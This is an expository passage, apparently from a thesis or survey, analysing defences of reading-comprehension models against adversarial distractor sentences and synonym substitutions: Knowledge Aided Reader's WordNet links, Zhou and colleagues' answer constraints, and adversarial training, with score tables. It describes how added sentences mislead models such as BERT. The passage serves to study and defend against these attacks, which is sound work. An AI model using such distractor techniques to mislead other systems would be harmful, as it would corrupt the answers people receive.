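Wang and Bansal's WordNet features mark a word in the question or passage if the other contains a synonym or antonym of it, but they don't indicate where. Wang and Jiang's Knowledge Aided Reader (KAR) also uses the positions. It links each word to the related words in the passage and uses these links to guide its attention. They trained KAR only on ordinary SQuAD examples, so it had not seen AddSent's attack, whereas training on AddSentDiverse prepares a system for AddSent's template.

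KAR has two versions. Wang and Jiang described the first in *Exploring Machine Reading Comprehension with Explicit Knowledge* (2018) and tested it only on clean passages. They published the final version in 2019 and tested it on distractors as well. Wang's doctoral thesis, *Neural-Based Knowledge Transfer in Natural Language Processing* (2021), describes the final version again in full.

### The argument for general knowledge

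Wang and Jiang blame a lack of general knowledge for both the number of training examples that machines need and the drop in performance that misleading sentences cause. A system learns something about words from its training examples, but they call this knowledge implicit. It is spread across the network's parameters, where nobody can read it or control how much there is. They call knowledge explicit if a person can inspect and adjust it before the system uses it.

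The argument is more convincing about training examples than about distractors. A system without a database must learn from examples which words are related. But to reject a sentence about NBC when the question is about ABC, a reader only needs to notice that the names differ. Knowledge about words could still help indirectly, by making the correct sentence easier to recognise when it is worded differently from the question.

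### From synsets to links

WordNet groups words into synsets, sets of words that share a meaning. A word with several meanings belongs to several synsets. Relations link synsets, for example a broader term to a narrower one, a part to a whole, or an adjective such as "cold" to the attribute it describes, "temperature".

Wang and Jiang join these relations into chains and call each step a hop. Keratin is a substance found in feathers, a feather is part of a bird, and a parrot is a kind of bird, so a chain of three hops leads from "keratin" to "parrot". With no limit on the number of hops, a word could reach every synset in WordNet, which would make the links useless. Wang and Jiang therefore limit each chain to at most k hops.

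Let S(w) be the synsets that contain the word w. Let S\*(w, k) be the extended set, which consists of S(w) and every synset that a chain of at most k hops can reach from it. The word w₁ has a link to the word w₂ if

S\*(w₁, k) ∩ S(w₂) ≠ ∅,

that is, if at least one synset of w₂ is in the extended set of w₁.

In one of the paper's examples from SQuAD, the question is "In what borough is the garment business prominent?" and the passage says that the city's garment industry "is showing a resurgence in Brooklyn". "Borough" and "Brooklyn" have no synset in common, so they are not linked when k is 0. They are linked when k is 1, because Brooklyn is a borough and WordNet connects the broader term to the narrower one in one hop. In another example, the question asks what a teacher can use to "help" students learn, and the passage says that a lesson plan can "facilitate" learning. These two words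 share a synset, so they are linked even when k is 0. Any word in WordNet that occurs in both the question and the passage is also linked when k is 0, because both occurrences have the same synsets.

For each word in the question or passage, the procedure records the positions of the passage words it has a link to, excluding the word's own position. KAR receives only these positions from WordNet, not the relations or the number of hops.

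The rule also ignores context. Wang gives the example of a bank manager walking along the waterside, where WordNet connects "bank" to "waterside" although this bank is a business. Misleading links can occur even without any hops. According to NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet*, a guide to the software that Wang and Jiang used to search the database, the synsets of "dog" include one for the verb "chase" and one for "frank", the sausage. The system must therefore learn which links to ignore. This is one reason to use the links in attention, which can weight each link according to context.

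### Attention between the question and the passage

KAR computes a context vector for each word, a list of 600 numbers that depends on the word and its neighbours. An ordinary reader such as BiDAF would then compare the context vector of every passage word with that of every question word. KAR adds information from the linked words before making this comparison.

Suppose a word has the context vector c and its linked words have the context vectors z₁, z₂ and so on. KAR gives each linked word a score,

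tᵢ = v · tanh(W zᵢ + U c),

where v, W and U are weights learned in training and tanh is a function that squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1,

aᵢ = exp(tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(tⱼ),

and uses them to calculate a weighted average of the linked words' vectors,

c⁺ = Σᵢ aᵢ zᵢ.

If a word has no links, c⁺ is zero. A further layer of the network combines c and c⁺ into an enriched vector, c\*.

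In the borough example, the enriched vector for "borough" includes part of the vector for "Brooklyn". If "borough" also links to another passage word, the shares determine how much each linked word contributes. The vector for "Brooklyn" includes nothing from "borough", because links lead only to passage words and "borough" occurs only in the question.

KAR then compares each passage word with each question word. If p\* and q\* are their enriched vectors, the similarity is

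s(p, q) = u · [p\*; q\*; p\* ⊙ q\*],

where u is another set of learned weights, the semicolons join vectors end to end, and ⊙ multiplies them number by number. BiDAF uses the same formula with the original context vectors. "Borough" and "Brooklyn" now have some content in common, so the system can learn to give the pair a high similarity even if their original vectors are far apart.

KAR uses the similarities to compute attention. For each passage word, it converts that word's similarities with the question words into weights that sum to one, then uses them to average the question's context vectors. The average summarises the part of the question most relevant to that word. A similar calculation in the other direction summarises the passage, and KAR combines the results into a new vector for each passage word that also reflects the question.

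### Attention within the passage

Many readers then apply self-attention to the passage, usually by giving each word a weighted average of the vectors of all the passage words. Wang and Jiang consider this unnecessary and distracting, since most words in a passage have little to do with one another. In KAR, a word receives information only from the passage words it is linked to, and a word without links receives none. The calculation is the same as for c⁺, except that it uses the vectors produced by the previous step.

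When the system compares the passage with the question, WordNet links therefore add information, but every pair of words still gets a similarity score. In self-attention, the links determine which words can interact at all. This restriction could make a system more robust for a reason unrelated to word knowledge, because an added sentence has fewer ways to affect the rest of the passage.

After self-attention, KAR selects the answer span in the same way as other readers.

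### Scores without adversarial training

Wang compares KAR with five other systems, the only single models in the top twenty of the SQuAD leaderboard in October 2018 whose developers had reported scores on AddSent and AddOneSent. The last row of the table is a version of KAR with ordinary attention. Wang reports only how far its scores fell below KAR's, so the figures here are KAR's scores minus those differences. Clean scores are for the development set.

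| System | Clean | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAR | 84.9 | 60.1 | 72.3 |
| R.M-Reader | 86.3 | 58.5 | 67.0 |
| FusionNet | 83.6 | 51.4 | 60.7 |
| RaSoR+TR+LM | 84.0 | 47.0 | 57.0 |
| SAN | 84.1 | 46.6 | 56.5 |
| QANet | 83.8 | 45.2 | 55.7 |
| KAR with ordinary attention | 80.7 | 52.3 | 63.2 |

KAR scores highest under both attacks, although R.M-Reader does better on clean passages. KAR leads R.M-Reader by 5.3 points on AddOneSent but by only 1.6 on AddSent, and a difference in training runs could account for the smaller gap.

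KAR's lead on AddSent may also come partly from the choice of k. Wang and Jiang chose the value that gave the best result on the development set, and Jia and Liang took the questions for AddSent from the same set. KAR scored 1.4 points lower on SQuAD's hidden test set than on the development set, while R.M-Reader, FusionNet, RaSoR+TR+LM and SAN all scored 0.2 or 0.3 points higher on the test set. This suggests that KAR's design fits the development questions slightly better than new ones, and some of that advantage could carry over to AddSent. It would probably not explain the whole lead on AddOneSent.

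QANet's figures are harder to interpret. Its test score of 89.3 is 5.5 points above its development score, so the two scores probably belong to different versions of the system. The table does not make clear which version was tested on the distractor sentences.

None of the systems in the table had adversarial training. The comparison can therefore show that KAR withstands distractors better than other systems that never trained on them, but not that explicit knowledge is a better defence than adversarial training. After training on AddSentDiverse, Wang and Bansal's system scored 76.95 on AddSent, almost 17 points more than KAR, but it had the advantage of training on distractors made from the same template as those in the test.

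### How much the attention contributes

To test whether general knowledge was responsible for the result, Wang and Jiang replaced both knowledge-aided attention mechanisms with ordinary ones. They took the mechanism that compares the passage with the question from BiDAF, and self-attention from another reader, R-NET. This lowered the score by 7.8 points on AddSent and 9.1 on AddOneSent, but also by 4.2 on clean passages.

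More than half of the loss on AddSent from replacing knowledge-aided attention with ordinary attention also occurs on passages without a distractor. The robustness gap on AddSent is 24.8 points for KAR and 28.4 for the version with ordinary attention, a difference of 3.6. On AddOneSent the gaps are 12.6 and 17.5, a difference of 4.9. Knowledge-aided attention seems to give some protection against distractors, but a good part of its benefit is that KAR is more accurate on ordinary passages.

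KAR is fairly robust even with ordinary attention. That version scores higher on both attacks than every rival except R.M-Reader, even though its clean score is about three points below theirs. The full KAR leads SAN by 13.5 points on AddSent, and the version with ordinary attention still leads by 5.7. Some other feature of KAR's design or training must explain that remaining lead, unless the developers scored their systems differently.

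The replacement also cannot show that the remaining benefit comes from knowledge. Besides removing the links, it removes the layers that add linked words to a vector and allows every passage word to interact with every other. Any of these changes could affect how the system responds to an added sentence.

To separate the effects, a control could give each word as many links as in KAR but point them at random passage words, with the same network trained from scratch. If this version did as well as KAR on AddSent, the benefit would come from the extra layers or from limiting self-attention to a few words. If it did no better than the version with ordinary attention, the benefit would come from the choice of links. A second control could link only repeated words, which needs no database, and would show how much WordNet adds to simple matching. Wang and Jiang report neither, and Wang's thesis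 repeats the original experiment without adding a control.

### The effect of more hops

Changing the maximum number of hops is a better test in one respect, because the network stays the same and only the links change. Wang and Jiang did this with both versions of KAR, but only on clean passages.

| Maximum hops | Links per word | F1, first version | F1, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 79.8 | 82.8 |
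| 1 | 0.63 | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 80.4 | 83.5 |
| 3 | 2.21 | 81.1 | 84.9 |
| 4 | 3.68 | 80.7 | 84.3 |
| 5 | 5.58 | 80.5 | 83.8 |

Both versions improve up to three hops and then get worse. The differences between neighbouring rows are small, but the pattern is the same in two networks of different design, so it is unlikely to be an accident of training. According to Wang and Jiang, this happens because longer chains find useful links that shorter ones miss, but a growing proportion of the links have nothing to do with the answer.

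Some of the 2.1-point improvement may come simply from giving self-attention more links to use, and random links might have had a similar effect. With no hops, there is an average of 0.39 links per word. Since a word can only have a whole number of links, at least 61 percent of words have none and receive nothing from self-attention. Allowing three hops raises the average to 2.21, and far more words can take part.

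The fall after three hops is harder to explain this way, because if KAR only needed more connections, five hops should score higher than three, but the score drops by 1.1 points. It therefore seems to matter which words are linked, or at least there can be too many links. Testing random links at each of the six densities would show which explanation is right.

Wang and Jiang varied the number of hops only on clean passages, so their results do not show whether three hops is also best against distractors. Longer chains might do more harm on passages with distractors, because they could create new links between the question and the added sentence.

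### Training on fewer questions

Wang and Jiang also tested the claim that general knowledge reduces the need for training examples. They trained KAR and their own copies of SAN and QANet on 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of SQuAD's training questions, leaving out the extra training data that QANet's developers had used. KAR scored much higher than both at every training-set size, on clean passages as well as on AddSent and AddOneSent.

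The same researchers trained and scored all three systems, so these comparisons avoid one weakness of the main table. Wang's plausible explanation for the result is that the same link between two words can occur in many passages, so what the system learns about using it from a few examples also applies to many examples it has not seen. Glockner and colleagues' results on contradictions support the general idea.

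But the experiment does not include KAR with ordinary attention, which was already well ahead of SAN and QANet on distractors when all three had the full training data. Without it, one cannot tell how much of KAR's advantage on small training sets comes from the links. Wang also cites another result as evidence for the value of general knowledge: after a single pass through the training data, KAR scored 80.8 on clean passages, more than BiDAF's final score of 77.3. That difference could also be due to KAR having a better network, regardless of the links.

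Wang and Jiang reduced the training data by drawing one, two, three or four questions for each passage, so even the smallest set included every training passage. The experiment therefore shows how KAR performs with fewer questions about familiar subjects. Removing whole articles would have been a harder test, because KAR would have had to read about subjects absent from its training data.

### Links compared with knowledge in vectors

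Instead of using explicit links, researchers more commonly convert the contents of a knowledge base into vectors and add these to the vectors of the words in the text. The knowledge vectors can convey more than a link does, because they can distinguish between relations such as "part of" and "kind of". Wang objects that nobody can understand or control how the system uses the knowledge after the conversion.

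KAR is easier to inspect because a person can list the links for any passage and see the chain behind each one. They can also change the number of links by adjusting k. But how the system uses a link still depends on learned weights, which are as hard to interpret as those of any other neural network.

Wang believes that the explicit method also works better, and compares KAR's clean score of 84.9 with the 79.7 of a system by Weissenborn and colleagues. Their system encodes knowledge from Wikipedia and ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, in vectors. But the two systems also differ in their networks and sources of knowledge, so the comparison is weak evidence that the explicit method is better. Even with ordinary attention and no WordNet knowledge, KAR scores 80.7, a point more than Weissenborn's system.

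The first version of KAR allows a closer comparison because it used both the links and an extra vector for each word, which combined the vectors of the word's WordNet synonyms. When Wang and Jiang removed the extra vector, the clean score fell from 81.1 to 79.5, so the synonym vectors were at least useful alongside the links. The loss of 1.6 points was slightly larger than the 1.3 points gained by increasing the number of hops from zero to three. The final version scored higher without the synonym vectors, but Wang and Jiang also changed other parts of the network, so this does not show that the vectors had become unnecessary.

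### Why the links cannot mark a contradiction

KAR's links indicate where the matching word is but not how it is related, so "facilitate" is linked to "help" in the same way that "keratin" is linked to "parrot". Wang and Bansal's features do distinguish synonyms from antonyms, but they do not indicate the matching word's position.

AddSent often replaces a word with its antonym when it creates a distractor, so it matters whether KAR's links include antonymy. Wang says that KAR uses the sixteen types of relation between synsets available in NLTK, but does not list them all. NLTK's documentation lists sixteen, and antonymy is not among them. WordNet defines antonymy as a relation between individual words, not between the meanings that synsets represent. In NLTK, requesting the antonyms of the synset for "good" produces an error, while requesting those of the word "good" within that synset returns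 "bad". No hop in KAR's chains can therefore lead directly from a word to its antonym.

Opposites can still be linked indirectly. WordNet's glossary gives "light" and "heavy" as two values of the attribute "weight". The attribute relation works in both directions, so one hop leads from "heavy" to "weight" and another from "weight" to "light". Wang and Jiang allow three hops, so KAR links these opposites just as it links synonyms. Replacing "heavy" with "light" would give the distractor another link to the question rather than count against the distractor.

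Names can produce the same result. Suppose the passage about Brooklyn also contained this distractor: "The furniture business is prominent in the borough of Queens." If WordNet also lists Queens as a borough, "borough" in the question is linked to both names. The links can help the system identify either name as the right type of answer, but not which borough has the garment business. To do that, the system must distinguish furniture from garments, and no link marks this difference as a conflict.

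KAR could in principle learn to detect some opposites without labels, since it receives the linked words' vectors along with the links. But this would be difficult to learn from SQuAD's ordinary passages, because KAR starts from GloVe vectors, which are often similar for opposites.

The links are more likely to help by strengthening the correct sentence. In the same example, the distractor repeats "borough", "business" and "prominent" from the question, while the correct sentence repeats only "garment". A system without the links can already match repeated words, so linking them adds little. The link from "borough" to "Brooklyn" is more useful because it connects the correct sentence to the question in a way its wording does not. Since the probabilities of the possible answers sum to one, raising the probability of "Brooklyn" lowers that of "Queens", even if the system has found nothing wrong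 with the distractor.

This would explain how KAR's gains differ between clean passages and AddSent. A system that more easily recognises a reworded answer sentence should improve on clean passages, and somewhat more when a distractor competes with that sentence. The ablation showed gains of 4.2 points on clean passages and 7.8 on AddSent.

If the explanation is right, KAR's advantage should be greatest when the answer sentence uses different but related words, and small when it already repeats the question's wording. Sorting the AddSent results by shared wording, as Jia and Liang did for BiDAF, would test this. KAR should also lose much of its protection when the correct sentence is absent, because the links would have nothing to strengthen except the distractor. SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, would have allowed a test of this, but Wang left it out, arguing that deciding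 whether a question has an answer is a separate problem.

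## Linguistic constraints on the answer, tested on unseen attacks

KAR's links show that two words are related, but not whether they agree or conflict. Zhou and colleagues use word knowledge that does make this distinction, and they apply it later than KAR does, after an ordinary reader has calculated the probability of each possible answer. Their method raises the probability of answers from sentences that agree with the question and lowers the probability of answers from sentences that conflict with it. They compared the method with adversarial training on the same readers and data, and tested both on a kind of alteration that was missing from the training examples. This makes their experiment the most direct comparison of the two defences.

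They give two reasons for applying knowledge to the output. First, knowledge added as an extra input passes through many layers of the network and may have little influence by the end. Second, a judgement about a pair of words is more useful than a label on each word. Knowing that "1790s" and "1780s" differ helps a model reject the wrong decade, but knowing only that both are dates does not.

### Reweighting the answers

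The method is a form of posterior regularization, a general technique for imposing rules on a model that produces probabilities. Let p(y) be the probability the reader gives to answer y. Each constraint l gives the answer a score fₗ(y), which is positive if the answer's sentence agrees with the question and negative if it conflicts. The method looks for a new set of probabilities, q, that stays close to p but favours answers with high scores. In simplified form, q minimises

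Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)) − C Σₗ λₗ Σ q(y) fₗ(y).

The first part measures how far q has moved from p and is zero if they are the same. The second rewards high constraint scores, where λₗ is the weight of constraint l and C sets the influence of all the constraints together. The solution is

q(y) = p(y) × exp(C Σₗ λₗ fₗ(y)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

Take a passage that names New York as America's largest city since the 1790s, and then says that Philadelphia had the most people in the U.S. in the 1780s. The question asks for the largest city in America in the 1780s. Suppose the reader gives "New York" a probability of 0.7 and "Philadelphia" 0.3, and that a single constraint scores them −1 and +1. If C and the weight are both 1, the new values before division by Z are

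0.7 × e⁻¹ = 0.258 and 0.3 × e = 0.815,

which become 0.24 and 0.76. The system now answers "Philadelphia".

The constraints can correct a wrong answer only if the reader is not too confident in it. With these scores, they multiply the odds in favour of the right answer by e², or about 7.4, so "New York" would still rank first if its original probability were above 0.88.

These constraints compare the question with a whole sentence, so all the candidate answers in that sentence get the same score. The constraints help to choose the sentence, but the reading model must still choose the words within it.

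### Entities, words and verbs

The entity constraint pairs the names, places and dates in the question with those in the answer's sentence. Each pair counts as +1 if the two mean the same thing and −1 if they differ. A small attention network gives each pair a weight, and the score is the weighted sum. In the example, the New York sentence has one matching pair, "America" and "America", and one conflicting pair, "1780s" and "1790s". If the weights were 0.2 and 0.8, the score would be 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The weights matter because a sentence can match the question in several unimportant details and differ in the one that decides the answer.

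The lexical constraint does the same for adjectives, adverbs and noun phrases. If a question asked about the smallest city, for example, the word "largest" in a sentence would count against an answer from that sentence.

The predicate constraint compares verbs. Zhou and colleagues found it hard to write a rule for when two series of verbs mean the same thing, so they trained a neural network to score each pair between −1 and 1. The network should learn, for example, that a sentence about what caused the Black Death does not answer a question about who discovered the bacterium. This constraint uses no database, so it is not explicit knowledge in the same sense as the other two.

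### Deciding whether two words agree

The judgements for the entity and lexical constraints come from a fixed series of checks on pairs of words. The procedure ignores a pair if the words have different parts of speech or entity types, or if their surrounding texts share fewer than three words. It counts a remaining pair as equivalent if the words are identical, if WordNet lists them as synonyms, or if ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, records that one is a kind of the other or that they are related. Abbreviations such as "U.S." also match the full name. It counts a pair as different if one word is the other with a negative prefix, as in "possible" and "impossible", or if either database lists them as opposites.

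Under an additional rule, two names count as different unless they pass one of the tests for equivalence. This deals with the main weakness of WordNet features, which cannot mark a changed name. Changed names were also the most common alteration in the distractors that Jia and Liang examined.

The same rule could cause errors when a sentence refers to someone by another name, since a full name and a nickname would count as a conflict unless ConceptNet connects them. The order of the checks could cause the opposite error, because the procedure accepts related words as equivalent before it looks for antonyms. If ConceptNet records opposites such as "hot" and "cold" as related, the constraint would treat them as a match.

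The requirement for three shared words nearby removes many irrelevant pairs, but it also limits how well the constraints can handle paraphrases. A thorough rewording of the question could leave too few words in common, and then the databases have no effect.

### Training the reader and the constraints together

The databases determine which pairs agree, but the weights and the verb network have to be learned. Zhou and colleagues adapted a training method from earlier work on combining neural networks with rules. *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (2016) trained a "student" network to imitate a "teacher", which was the same network with its output corrected by rules that were fixed by hand. Hu, Yang and colleagues then developed a way to learn the rules along with the network in *Deep Neural Networks with Massive Learned Knowledge*, and applied it to judging whether sentences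 are positive or negative.

In the version for reading, the reader first trains in the usual way. The procedure then repeats these steps on small batches of examples:

1. It calculates the reader's probabilities p and the constraint scores, and combines them into q.
2. It updates the reader to increase log p(correct answer) + β Σ q(y) log p(y). The first term is ordinary training, and the second makes the reader's own probabilities more like the corrected ones.
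3. It updates the constraints so that their weighted total is close to +1 for the correct answer or a reworded version of its sentence, and close to −1 for irrelevant or misleading sentences.
4. It adjusts the weights λₗ to give the correct answer a higher probability under q.

The worked example uses the targets of +1 and −1 as its scores, so a well-trained set of constraints should contribute a factor of roughly 7.4.

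Zhou and colleagues set β to 0.005, so imitating the corrected answers has one two-hundredth of the weight of ordinary training. The system also uses q, not p, for its final answers, so the constraints still apply after training. Most of the benefit therefore probably comes from correcting each answer as the system produces it. Scoring the trained reader with the constraints switched off would have settled this, but Zhou and colleagues report no such test.

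### A dataset with both kinds of alteration

Zhou and colleagues could find no dataset that tested overstability and oversensitivity together, so they made one. It contains three kinds of example.

| Kind of example | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD question | 45,005 | 9,981 |
| Meaning changed | 51,696 | 8,032 |
| Meaning kept | 23,579 | 5,590 |

The examples with changed meaning are either AddSent passages, which have a distractor but still contain the answer, or unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0. For *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018), crowdworkers wrote more than 50,000 of these unanswerable questions to resemble ones that the passage does answer. A strong system that scored 86 on the original SQuAD scored 66 on SQuAD 2.0. Zhou and colleagues do not report what proportion of these examples comes from each source.

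For the examples with the same meaning, they replaced adjectives, adverbs and noun phrases with synonyms, either in the question or in the sentence that contains the answer.

Zhou and colleagues tested three readers: R-NET, Mnemonic Reader and the base version of BERT. Each could also choose "unanswerable", and most learned to do so. The team therefore scored only the meaning-changing examples that have an answer, which should leave the AddSent passages.

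The four training conditions were the original examples alone, adversarial training on the whole mixture, the mixture with extra input features, and the mixture with constraints. Adversarial training here means training on altered text, not on altered word vectors. The extra features describe individual words, for example by part of speech or entity type. Zhou and colleagues did not test these features on BERT because its input format is fixed.

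### Results after training on the mixture

The scores are F1, and the overall figure covers all three kinds of test example together.

| Reader | Training | Original | Meaning changed | Meaning kept | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-NET | Originals only | 74.9 | 37.9 | 65.1 | 60.0 |
| R-NET | Adversarial | 68.3 | 65.6 | 63.0 | 66.1 |
| R-NET | Adversarial, with features | 69.7 | 63.3 | 64.4 | 66.3 |
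| R-NET | Adversarial, with constraints | 69.8 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 70.1 |
| Mnemonic Reader | Originals only | 76.5 | 41.9 | 67.0 | 62.5 |
| Mnemonic Reader | Adversarial | 69.3 | 69.0 | 63.6 | 67.8 |
| Mnemonic Reader | Adversarial, with features | 71.8 | 65.6 | 65.6 | 68.2 |
| Mnemonic Reader | Adversarial, with constraints | 72.8 | 72.4 | 69.7 | 71.9 |
| BERT | Originals only | 82.7 | 48.8 | 73.1 | 68.9 |
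| BERT | Adversarial | 79.0 | 84.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| BERT | Adversarial, with constraints | 82.8 | 85.7 | 80.8 | 83.3 |

Adversarial training improves all three readers by 27 to 35 points on the meaning-changing examples. It makes R-NET and Mnemonic Reader slightly worse on synonyms, even though the mixture contains more than 23,000 such examples. BERT improves on both kinds, by 35.3 points when the meaning changes and by 3.4 when it stays the same. Zhou and colleagues conclude that adversarial training cannot deal with both faults at once and state that their findings hold for all three readers, but BERT's results suggest that the conflict between the two aims may depend on the reader.

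Adding the constraints to adversarial training improves the results in every column. The gain is larger on synonyms (6.8, 6.1 and 4.3 points for the three readers) than on changed meanings (5.2, 3.4 and 1.6). Once a reader has seen thousands of distractors, knowledge seems more useful for accepting a reworded sentence than for rejecting a misleading one. If a trained reader's main problem were missing conflicts, one would expect the larger gain on changed meanings.

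The input features have little effect overall and lower the scores on changed meanings. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that knowledge works better at the output. However, the features mark a word as a date or a noun, while the constraints encode whether two words agree, so the comparison also varies the kind of knowledge used. A fairer test would have used the same word pairs at the input and the output, for instance with input marks for synonyms and antonyms like Wang and Bansal's.

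### Training on one kind and testing on the other

The more revealing experiment trains each reader on only one kind of alteration and tests it on the kind missing from training. The table below gives the results. Its column for originals comes from the previous table and shows the reader without any adversarial training.

| Trained on | Tested on | Reader | Originals only | Adversarial training | With constraints |
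|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning changed | Meaning kept | R-NET | 65.1 | 51.7 | 67.5 |
| Meaning changed | Meaning kept | Mnemonic Reader | 67.0 | 52.0 | 68.4 |
| Meaning changed | Meaning kept | BERT | 73.1 | 26.4 | 66.1 |
| Meaning kept | Meaning changed | R-NET | 37.9 | 33.4 | 49.5 |
| Meaning kept | Meaning changed | Mnemonic Reader | 41.9 | 35.5 | 55.9 |
| Meaning kept | Meaning changed | BERT | 48.8 | 48.8 | 77.2 |

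Training only on changed meanings makes every reader worse at handling synonyms. Mnemonic Reader scores 15 points lower than the version trained on originals, and BERT scores almost 47 points lower. These readers had become much better at resisting distractors, so testing with AddSent alone would have made the training look successful.

The constraints prevent most of this damage, but they hardly improve on ordinary training. Against synonyms, R-NET and Mnemonic Reader trained on distractors with the constraints score 2.4 and 1.4 points higher than the versions trained on originals, while BERT scores 7 points lower.

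The gains are larger in the other direction. After training only on synonyms, the constrained readers score between 11.6 and 28.4 points higher on changed meanings than the versions trained on originals. None of these readers had trained on AddSent's distractors, so this is the experiment's closest test of whether knowledge can replace such training. With the constraints, BERT gains 28.4 points, about 80 percent of the 35.3 points it gains from adversarial training on the full mixture. The proportion is 52 percent for Mnemonic Reader and 42 percent for R-NET. By comparison, Wang and Bansal's WordNet features alone raised the AddSent score by about two points.

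Much of the difference probably comes from changed names, which the entity constraint treats as a conflict by default. Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the ablation in this setting, so this explanation is untested.

### Why BERT refused to answer

BERT's score of 26.4 on synonyms is much lower than one would expect from oversensitivity alone. The unanswerable questions in the training data are another possible explanation.

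If the readers in this experiment trained only on meaning-changing examples, as Zhou and colleagues describe, then every answerable question came with a passage containing an AddSent distractor, and every unaltered passage came with an unanswerable question from SQuAD 2.0. A reader could therefore learn to predict "unanswerable" whenever there was no distractor. This shortcut would fail on all the synonym examples, which have no distractor and always have an answer. BERT may have learned the pattern more thoroughly than the two weaker readers.

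A similar pattern could explain an oddity in the main results. After adversarial training, BERT scores 84.1 on passages with distractors but only 79.0 on original ones, even though a misleading sentence should not make a passage easier. In the mixture, however, a distractor indicates that the question has an answer, while an unaltered passage may come with an unanswerable question. The test questions also differ between the columns, so their difficulty could explain some of the gap.

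Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) show in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* how much refusals can lower a score. They trained one copy of BERT on the original SQuAD and another on SQuAD 2.0, then tested both on answerable questions, with and without an appended distractor.

| BERT trained on | Without distractor | With distractor |
|---|---|---|
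| Original SQuAD | 88.4 | 63.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 78.4 | 55.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0, not allowed to refuse | 88.5 | 69.6 |

When it could refuse to answer, BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, scored lower than the copy trained on the original SQuAD, both on ordinary passages and under attack. When Tran and colleagues removed that option, the same model regained the 10 points it had lost on ordinary passages and scored almost 6 points higher than the other copy under attack. On 14.7 percent of the answerable test questions, it had switched from a correct answer to a refusal after the distractor was added. RoBERTa and SpanBERT, two successors to BERT, did this on about 20 percent. Forcing an answer also helped on other data. Averaged over the three models and five other question-answering datasets, those trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 42.3 under attack, compared with 39.3 for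 those trained on the original SQuAD.

Tran and colleagues suspect that these models find the sentence most similar to the question and use it to decide whether the question has an answer. They tested this with a distractor that repeats the question's wording but puts "not" before an adjective. For example, when the question asks which choice is typically left independent, the added sentence says that the "base64 choice is typically left not independent". BERT's score fell from 84.8 to 24.2. In 45 percent of all cases, it had answered correctly without the distractor but gave no answer with it, apparently because it detected the contradiction in the added sentence and did not use the correct sentence elsewhere in the passage.

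If the same habit caused BERT's collapse in the cross-evaluation, the constraints may have helped simply by favouring answers over refusals. "Unanswerable" does not come from any sentence in the passage, so its constraint score is presumably zero, while an answer from a matching sentence has a positive score. The rise from 26.4 to 66.1 would then overstate how much the constraints improved BERT's reading of synonyms. Repeating the test without the option to refuse would show the size of this effect.

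The explanation does not apply to the reverse direction. The synonym examples contain no unanswerable questions, and BERT scored 48.8 on changed meanings whether it had trained on synonyms or originals. The rise to 77.2 with constraints is therefore better evidence that knowledge helps.

### How unseen the attacks were

The readers had not trained on the missing kind of alteration, but Zhou and colleagues designed the constraints with both kinds in mind. The databases specify which words agree and which conflict, whatever the reader trains on. The attack was therefore a less novel test of the constraints than of adversarial training.

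The synonym test in particular suits the constraints, because it replaces words with synonyms and the lexical constraint looks up synonyms. Zhou and colleagues do not name the source of their replacements, but if it was WordNet, the defence used the same list as the attack. WordNet features have the same advantage against AddSent's antonyms. Replacing a single word also leaves the surrounding text unchanged, which makes the requirement for three shared words easy to meet. The results do not show how the constraints would handle a question with a different structure or a name in another form.

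*DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese reading test that measures the two faults separately, comes closer to testing overstability in a way that no one could prepare for with a word list. Language experts looked for passages that already contained a tempting wrong answer of the right type. Without adding anything to the passage, they then wrote a new question whose wording overlapped with the text around that answer. Each of the roughly 800 questions in this part of the test misled at least one of the neural readers used to select them.

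The comparison also lacks a version with constraints but no adversarial examples of either kind. In the main experiment, the constrained readers trained on the whole mixture, so the results show what knowledge adds to adversarial training but not which defence is better on its own. Wang and Bansal's much smaller effect is easier to interpret because they included all four combinations of their two defences.

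### Which constraints matter

Zhou and colleagues removed the constraints from Mnemonic Reader one at a time and also tested each one alone. They trained every version on the full mixture.

| Constraints | Meaning changed | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0 | 63.6 |
| All three | 72.4 | 69.7 |
| Without entities | 71.0 | 67.4 |
| Without words | 71.6 | 66.5 |
| Without verbs | 71.8 | 69.2 |
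| Entities only | 70.5 | 66.3 |
| Words only | 70.2 | 66.8 |
| Verbs only | 66.3 | 63.3 |

Removing the entity constraint lowers performance most on attacks that change the meaning, while removing the lexical constraint lowers it most on attacks that preserve the meaning. This fits how the attacks alter the text, since distractors mostly change names and the synonym examples change ordinary words. Several of the differences are about a point and may only reflect variation between training runs.

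The verb constraint contributes little, and on its own it makes the reader worse than having no constraints, which contradicts Zhou and colleagues' summary that a single constraint is better than none. This result also serves as an accidental control. The version with only the verb constraint has an additional trained network and the same reweighting of answers, but no information from a database. If the benefit came from these extra parts and not from the knowledge in them, this version should have improved too. The control is imperfect because verbs may be less informative than names and adjectives.

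### Where the constrained reader fails

The constraints work as intended in the examples that Zhou and colleagues describe. A conflict between "Prussia" and "Warsaw" lowered the probability of a wrong date, and the pairs "television"/"TV" and "prizes"/"awards" raised the probability of a correct answer. They then examined 100 errors to find their causes.

In 28 cases, the software failed to extract basic words such as verbs or adjectives, which left the constraints with nothing to compare. In 31, it did not recognise that several words formed one entity, such as the date "15 June 1520", and so created the wrong pairs. In another 12, it found the pair but not the correct relation. The remaining 29 errors came from the model itself.

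Failures to extract or relate words correctly caused 71 of the 100 errors. A larger database could have corrected at most 12 of these, the ones with a wrong relation. Better software for identifying names and parts of speech could have corrected up to 59 others, assuming that the databases contained the necessary relations and the reading model then responded to them.

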